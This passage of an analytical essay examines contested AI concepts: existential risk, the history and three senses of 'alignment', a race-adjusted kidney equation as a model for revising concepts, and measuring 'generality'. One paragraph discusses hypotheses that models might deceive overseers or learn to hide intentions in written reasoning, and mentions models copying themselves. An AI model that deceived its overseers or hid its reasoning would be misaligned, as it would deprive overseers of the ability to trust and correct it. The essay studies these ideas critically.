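The TESCREAL critics have a better case against the concept of existential risk, because transhumanism influenced what Bostrom meant by it. He divided existential disasters into four categories. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. He defined the other three in terms of posthumanity, a future in which our descendants have far greater abilities than ours. In a "crunch", human life goes on, but people can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman in a way that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value.

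By this classification, it would be an existential disaster if people lived happily for a million years under a permanent ban on enhancing themselves. Most people would probably find that strange. The definition mentions only "potential", so someone could accept it and have a different view of what humanity's potential is, but they need some view. *Extinction of the human species* cites Bostrom's wording from 2013, which refers to the potential for "desirable future development" and so makes the value judgement explicit.

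Other writers use a narrower conception. In IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres pointed out in 2015 that people more often used the term for the extinction of our species. *Extinction of the human species* also gives the broad definition but uses the term only for risks of extinction. By contrast, Bostrom's institute stated in an FAQ quoted in *Existential risk* that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species. The two conceptions can give opposite answers.

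| Scenario | Extinction of our species | Bostrom's lost potential |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes, unless another intelligent species evolves |
| A dictatorship rules the whole world forever | No | Yes |
| People live well, but a permanent ban prevents them from becoming posthuman | No | Yes, a crunch |
| Digital descendants replace all humans and flourish | Yes | No, if their lives fulfil our potential |

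The last row matters for AI because two people could sign the same statement about reducing existential risk from AI and want incompatible futures. A company that planned to replace humanity with digital minds would be planning an existential disaster under the narrow conception, but might be planning a success under the broad one.

Critics also object that the concept makes other suffering seem small. Bostrom wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the two world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The phrase is callous, though he had already said that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable. A government that ignored a famine because it was not an existential risk would be misusing the concept, since the definition doesn't imply that only existential risks matter.

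Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also accuse AI companies of using existential risk to present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while releasing unsafe products. This claim about the concept's function is plausible, but Yudkowsky uses the same concept to argue that those companies should stop. To test the claim, researchers could check whether companies emphasise existential risk when raising money and stop talking about it when legislators propose strict limits on their work. They would also need to show that companies' use of the concept helps explain why it has lasted.

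The risk of human extinction is a valid concept, and people can use it without accepting transhumanism or longtermism. The conception based on lost potential is valid only for people who say what they think that potential is. Bostrom's first classification of such losses depended on a hope for posthumanity that many people don't share, and the critics are right that someone using the concept could inherit this hope without noticing.

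### How alignment got its name

In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned about machines that people cannot easily interrupt once they have started. He wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is what we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This warning is hard to object to, and anyone can see its point without knowing about Wiener's career. A critic could point out that his science of cybernetics grew partly out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns, though he later refused to do military research.

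He did not call the problem alignment. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* traces a similar use of the word to the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote in 1976 about "misalignment" between what people do and what their culture expects. Nobody seems to have found an AI researcher citing them, so the evidence shows only a shared word. The meanings also differ a little. Stokes and Hewitt were interested in "aligning actions", which were mostly verbal, such as excuses, disclaimers and apologies. These repair a conversation after someone has broken a norm but may not change what that person does next, whereas AI researchers usually want to change the behaviour itself.

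By 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell was using the phrase "value alignment". In late October 2014, drafts of a research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded under another name in 2000, still used the term "Friendly AI". By 20 November they used "aligned AI". One person involved recalls that Russell suggested the term, though he has reportedly said that he did not coin the name of the problem. MIRI left out "value" because it didn't want readers to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

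The name "alignment" therefore reached the field partly through MIRI, which Gebru and Torres connect with the TESCREAL movements. But Wiener had described the problem decades before those movements adopted it, and MIRI chose the name for clarity. If good origins made a concept reliable, alignment should be a more reliable concept than general intelligence.

### Three aims with one name

Whenever someone uses the word "alignment", Jha and colleagues suggest asking what that person wants to align and what they want to align it to. Jha and colleagues find three main answers in the literature.

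| Aim | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure, such as a chatbot's answers | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | An AI system as people use it in society | An outside standard, such as fairness or truthfulness |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that don't lead a system to take control |

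A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a company wants people to click on more videos and its recommendation program achieves this by making them addicted or polarised, the program is aligned in the sense of task reliability but misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness.

Jha and colleagues go further and argue that progress on one of these aims can set back another. Developers try to stop models from inventing facts, which makes the models more reliable, but people who fear a takeover may worry that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation will be better at deceiving its overseers. Developers can also train a model so that the reasoning it writes out never looks objectionable. That makes the text more acceptable to users, but it may teach the model to hide what it intends to do.

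The first of these examples is still a hypothesis. Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often reducing invented facts also improves the abilities a model would need to scheme, but they report no measurements. They also accept that some methods, such as filtering training data, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. Their argument shows that "alignment" covers several conceptions that can conflict, but not how often they do in practice.

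Even occasional conflicts can cause trouble for officials. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the three aims. A regulator worried about racial bias could order an alignment audit and receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers, because the auditor couldn't tell from the word "alignment" which test was needed.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that this sort of ambiguity is useful to AI developers. The public tends to hear "alignment" as moral harmony between machines and humanity. Technical researchers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model satisfies a record of people's preferences. A developer can benefit from the first meaning, then claim to have meant the second if someone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a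 blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". They note that an industry can reward ambiguous language even if everyone who uses it is sincere, so they don't accuse every speaker of lying.

The best evidence that LaCroix and colleagues offer concerns the word "reasoning" rather than "alignment". The researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, said they were leaving open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but the title of their paper states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". For alignment, LaCroix and colleagues describe the gap between the two meanings but give no comparable case of a developer using one and retreating to the other. One way to look for such cases would be to compare what companies promise about alignment in their advertising with what they guarantee in contracts.

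### From following instructions to human values

A well-known result shows how a reader can slide from one meaning to the other. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to follow instructions, and called them InstructGPT. Jha and colleagues quote their reason for doing so. Ordinary language models produced text that was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and so were "not aligned with their users". After the training, the people whom OpenAI hired to rate answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Someone might report this result in any of four ways:

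1. The raters preferred InstructGPT's answers.
2. InstructGPT is better at following instructions.
3. InstructGPT is better aligned.
4. InstructGPT is closer to sharing human values.

The experiment established the first statement and gave good evidence for the second. The third means the same as the second if "aligned" refers to task reliability. The fourth is a much larger claim, which the experiment doesn't support. But a reader who takes "aligned" to mean moral harmony will think the third and fourth mean the same thing.

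Ouyang and colleagues warned against this reading. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in general. They also found that, when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In this case, the model had become better at following instructions but had moved further from sharing human values.

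Alignment is a valid concept in each of its three conceptions, but readers can no longer tell from the word alone which one a writer means. Anyone who claims that a model is aligned needs to state what the researchers tested and whose intentions or standards they used. Eugenics had nothing to do with this ambiguity. Wiener's warning was sensible and MIRI chose the name with some care, but a sound origin does not vindicate a concept, because later users can still make it unclear.

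## Choosing to keep, restrict, redefine or replace the concept

The response should depend on what is wrong with the concept now, because its history may not reflect whether it needs changing. The table matches each possible finding to a response.

| What the checks find | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The concept shares only a word with something objectionable | Keep it | The name "AGI" and Spearman's "General Intelligence" |
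| People do harm with it by adding a premise | Keep it, state the premise openly, and limit the uses that depend on it | Using intelligence test scores to decide who may vote |
| The concept or its definition assumes something false | Redefine it without the assumption | Assuming that any two minds have an objective ranking |
| A test does not measure what its users say it measures | Keep the concept and find a new measure | Using a bar exam to judge whether a language model could practise law |
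| A harmful effect helps explain why people keep using the concept | Replace it or stop using it | Judging women by their chastity, if men promote the concept to restrain them |

More than one row may apply. A researcher could keep the concept of general intelligence, redefine it so that it no longer implies a single scale, and reject a particular test. Starting with the smallest change that removes the fault is usually best, because larger changes take more work and may discard something useful. If nobody knows whether an assumption is true, as with the idea that one inner ability produces all of a model's scores, researchers can leave it out of the definition until someone finds out.

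Disclosure alone is a weak response to misuse, since people who want to misuse a test can ignore a warning. A developer that publishes a test for AI models could also use its licence to forbid employers from using the test on job applicants. Replacing the concept needs the most evidence, because it is worthwhile only if it would reduce the harm. If officials would cause the same harm using another concept, reformers should focus on the officials instead.

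### Revising concepts on purpose

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Queloz (2022), in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, argues that a concept's history can guide this work by showing what people needed the concept for. History is not always necessary. The biologist William Bateson, for example, already knew that he wanted the concept of a gene to explain and predict inheritance. But few people could list everything they use the concept of knowledge for, so someone who wanted to improve it might learn from its history.

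Queloz takes his best example from Damian Cueni. Citizens use concepts such as democracy and the separation of powers to tell legitimate government from coercion. These concepts developed within countries and fit bodies like the World Trade Organization badly. Cueni suggests working out what the concepts achieve within countries, then finding other ways to achieve it internationally. The same approach would suit the concept of AGI. When officials ask whether a system is AGI, they may want to know, for example, whether it could replace most office workers. A regulator could identify what they want to know and investigate that directly.

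The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a well-known objection to such projects in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's proposal to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Strawson thought that an exact substitute doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, because it changes the subject. For example, someone who asks whether machines will ever be intelligent may feel cheated if a researcher redefines intelligence as a score on 12 benchmarks and answers yes.

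One reply is that people can stay on the same subject while a definition changes. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 so that Pluto no longer counted, those who objected were still arguing about planets. Another is to look at why someone asked the question. An employer who wants to know which jobs a model can do may need only its benchmark scores, if they predict performance at work. Strawson's objection succeeds for a philosopher who wants to know whether the model has a mind like ours, because the scores don't help answer that question. Changing the subject is sometimes an improvement, as it was when chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston a log contains, but anyone who abandons a question should say so and not pretend to have answered it.

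Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that what a word means depends partly on how other people have used it and on what it refers to in the world, and that no speaker controls these things. He still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, but he doubts they can know whether their efforts will work.

He is right that researchers who publish a definition of AGI can't make journalists follow it. But they can still define the word for one document, as a contract or a test manual can. People can also change a formula or a form without changing what any word means to the public, as American laboratories did when they revised a common kidney test.

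### A kidney test that used race

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. A high level suggests poor filtering, but muscular people also tend to have more creatinine.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the adjustment for race to an equation from 1999. Its developers found that Black participants had more creatinine than white participants of the same age, sex and measured kidney function. To explain this, they cited studies suggesting that Black people have more muscle on average, but those studies used poorly chosen samples and unreliable measurements. Staff had also assigned each participant's ethnicity by skin colour. The equation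 multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21. In 2009 the CKD-EPI research group published a better equation based on more people. In the group's data, kidney function was 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the new equation multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159.

The factor therefore described a real difference in the data, but it was a mistake to assume that it would hold for Black people everywhere. The largest group of Black participants, 1,807 people, came from an American study of patients with high blood pressure, nearly half of whom had incomes below $15,000 a year. The equation with the factor substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of Europeans with African ancestry. Mohottige and colleagues also report that many people had seen the 1999 equation as a step towards equality. Its best-known predecessor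 was based on 249 Canadian men in hospital whose race nobody had recorded.

The factor mattered most near a threshold. Kidney function below 60 (in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size) counts as chronic kidney disease. For a 53-year-old man with 1.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation estimates 52 if he isn't Black. If he is, it multiplies 52 by 1.159 and gives 60, so he may not be diagnosed without another sign of disease, such as protein in his urine.

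There were two ways to remove race. Some hospitals simply dropped the factor, which gives every such man an estimate of 52. CKD-EPI also went back to the data behind the 2009 equation and recalculated all the other numbers without using race. For men with creatinine above 0.9, the resulting 2021 equation is

142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age.

This gives an estimate of 55 for the man in the example, whatever his race, which is five lower than before if he is Black and three higher if he isn't. CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 other people whose kidney function researchers had measured directly.

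| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured value, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

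With the 2021 creatinine equation, large errors became about equally common in Black people and everyone else. But the equation underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in everyone else, so the gap between the two groups' median errors more than doubled. Adding cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, solves most of this problem but requires another test.

Results in other studies depend on the patients. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at Black participants with poor kidney function, whose measured filtration rate averaged 31.8. The 2009 equation gave an average of 34.9 with the factor and 30.1 without it, so dropping the factor brought the estimate closer to the measured value. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of patients in England,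 found that removing the factor did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. It also found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people.

The change also affects who gets a diagnosis. CKD-EPI estimated that the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, and lower the share among other adults from 11.7% to about 10.3%. That is roughly 600,000 more Black adults and 3 million fewer others. Patients whose estimated kidney function fell may be treated earlier, but their doctors may also withhold drugs they could safely take. Patients whose estimates rose risk later treatment and prescriptions that are unsafe for them.

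The clearest evidence of harm from the old equations comes from transplants. The equations made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, so some patients joined the waiting list late. From January 2023, the US transplant system required hospitals to find these patients and credit them with the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then slowly declined, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. These figures show the effect of returning lost time, not of using a new equation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), 7,484 of those credited got a kidney during the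 study.

The history, the accuracy of the estimates and the effects on patients contributed unequally to the case for change. The history gave researchers a reason to check the factor, since its supposed explanation rested on poor studies. But a correction can be useful even when the explanation for it is weak, and tests of accuracy had mixed results. Among the equations that used only creatinine, the 2009 equation had the smallest gap between the groups' median errors, but the 2021 equation had the smallest gap in how often large errors occurred.

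A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the 2021 creatinine equation anyway. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* gives four reasons for this: the equation does not use race, its developers included diverse participants, its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately. Neither the race factor's history nor greater accuracy is among them. The best justification is the effect on patients, because the old errors delayed care for Black Americans, who are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. That justification rests partly on a value judgement about which errors are worse. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, which the accuracy figures justify regardless of the factor's history.

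Doctors kept the same concept of kidney function throughout. They could measure kidney function directly in some patients, so they could compare new estimates with those measurements. AI researchers can't measure general intelligence directly, so they can't settle a dispute about two tests of it this way. They can check narrower claims this way, such as whether a coding benchmark predicts how many real bugs a model fixes.

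### Rewriting a claim about AGI

Suppose a company announces, "Our new agent is a major step towards AGI." Readers can't tell what the agent did, or what result would have made the sentence false. The company could write this instead (the numbers are invented):

> We gave the agent 400 software bugs that users reported after its training ended. It had four hours for each bug, with no internet access and no human help. It fixed 312 (78%). Last year's agent fixed 256 (64%) under the same conditions. On 200 insurance claims, both agents made the right decision 45% of the time.

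The new version names the tasks and gives the conditions, so another team could repeat the test. The bugs date from after the agent's training, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. With 400 bugs, the margin of error on the 78% is about four percentage points, so the improvement is probably not luck. Readers also learn that the agent got no better at insurance claims, which the word "AGI" would have hidden.

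The company should also decide before the test what would count as no progress, such as a gain of less than five points. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite work showing that machine-learning researchers often present exploratory experiments as though they had tested a hypothesis. If a company tries 50 kinds of task and reports only the three that improved, the announcement may be misleading even if every number is accurate.

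The company may also have meant that improvements like this will eventually add up to an AI with human breadth, which the rewritten version leaves out. The company can state that forecast separately: "By the end of 2028, we expect one agent to complete at least 90% of the tasks in each of these 20 occupations." Readers can check this later, but they can't check "a major step towards AGI" in the same way because nobody has agreed how many steps there are.

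### Speaking of generality instead

Dhar and colleagues propose a broader change, which is to replace the concept of intelligence with generality in AI evaluation. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests and keep only one, that a system should do well on many tasks. They drop the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that intelligence is a real capacity that explains the results.

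They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that fits all three. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a single ability. But the first engineer also worked from a list, which happened to include polo, and that robot might fail at a sport outside the list, such as one played in a swimming pool.

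The formal definition has the same limitation. It weights each task by a probability and defines a model's generality as its expected score across the tasks. Suppose there are three equally weighted tasks. Model A scores 90% on two of them and zero on the third, while model B scores 60% on all three. Both have a generality of 60%, though most people would call B more general.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide such differences. They therefore give a second definition, which arranges tasks by difficulty and looks at how a model's success is spread along that scale. If *h* is difficulty and ψ(*h*) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, the squared spread is

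*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where *h̄* is the average difficulty weighted by success. Generality is 1/*S*, so a smaller spread means more generality. The idea is that a general system handles everything up to some level and then fails, whereas a specialised one succeeds at some hard tasks and fails at easy ones.

Used alone, this formula gives odd results. Suppose one model completes every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another completes every task up to difficulty 4. For a model with a limit of *H*, *S*² is *H*³/12, so the first has a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 0.43. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, yet it counts as only an eighth as general. The formula therefore needs to be paired with a separate measure of capability, and it is useful mainly for comparing models that are about equally capable.

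The proposal also includes a proof that testing a model on *n* independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its average performance by a factor of about √*n*. Testing on 25 tasks would cut the error to about a fifth. This is a good reason to use many tasks if researchers pick them at random from those they care about. But they often choose tasks that are easy to mark, and adding more of those won't show how well a model does on the rest.

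"Generality" is no clearer than "intelligence" unless writers define it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that machine-learning researchers mean by it, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, its success on unfamiliar data, and whether its performance surprises people. A model could have one of these and lack another. For example, a medical model might accept text, scans and recordings but only diagnose lung disease.

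Some users also don't need generality. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays gains nothing if the software can also write poems. Dhar and colleagues answer that narrow systems break easily when their tasks change. That is a reason to test the X-ray software on scans from new machines and new patients, but not on unrelated tasks.

The proposal is still an improvement for reporting results. "This model has a high average across these 30 tasks" makes no claim about an inner cause, and it sounds less like praise than "this model is highly intelligent". But the average still puts every model on one scale, so it wouldn't satisfy Bender and Hanna. Researchers who adopt the term should name the tasks and publish the score for each.

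### What renaming can cost

An old assumption can easily return under a new name. Suppose a company replaces its "intelligence score" with a "generality score" to avoid implying an inner cause. If it then explains that a model solved a puzzle "because of its generality", it has brought that cause back. An editor can test whether more than the vocabulary has changed by putting the old word back and checking whether any sentence now makes a different claim.

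New measures also make results harder to compare. When a laboratory adopts the 2021 equation, the estimate for the Black patient in the example drops from 60 to 55, although his kidneys haven't changed. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that American health systems have adopted the equation unevenly, so a patient who changes hospitals could see a similar change. Doctors can recalculate old estimates if they still have the creatinine results. To rescore old models when a benchmark changes, AI developers would need to keep the models, or at least their answers to each question. They could also publish old and new scores together for a year or two.

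Missing records can make it impossible to repair past harm. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for credit, but 104 of them lacked the necessary laboratory documents. Changing a term can cause a milder version of this problem. If AI researchers stopped writing "general intelligence", a student who searched for the new term could miss decades of criticism of the old one. Laws and contracts that used the old term would also need amending, or courts would have to decide whether the new one meant the same thing. Authors can reduce these problems by mentioning the old term once and explaining how the new one differs.

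A revision can also remove a citation without changing the method. Bubeck's team at Microsoft deleted the 1994 editorial and did not have to change any test scores. After any revision, it helps to check which results or decisions changed. Kidney patients, for example, received new estimates, and some moved up the transplant list.
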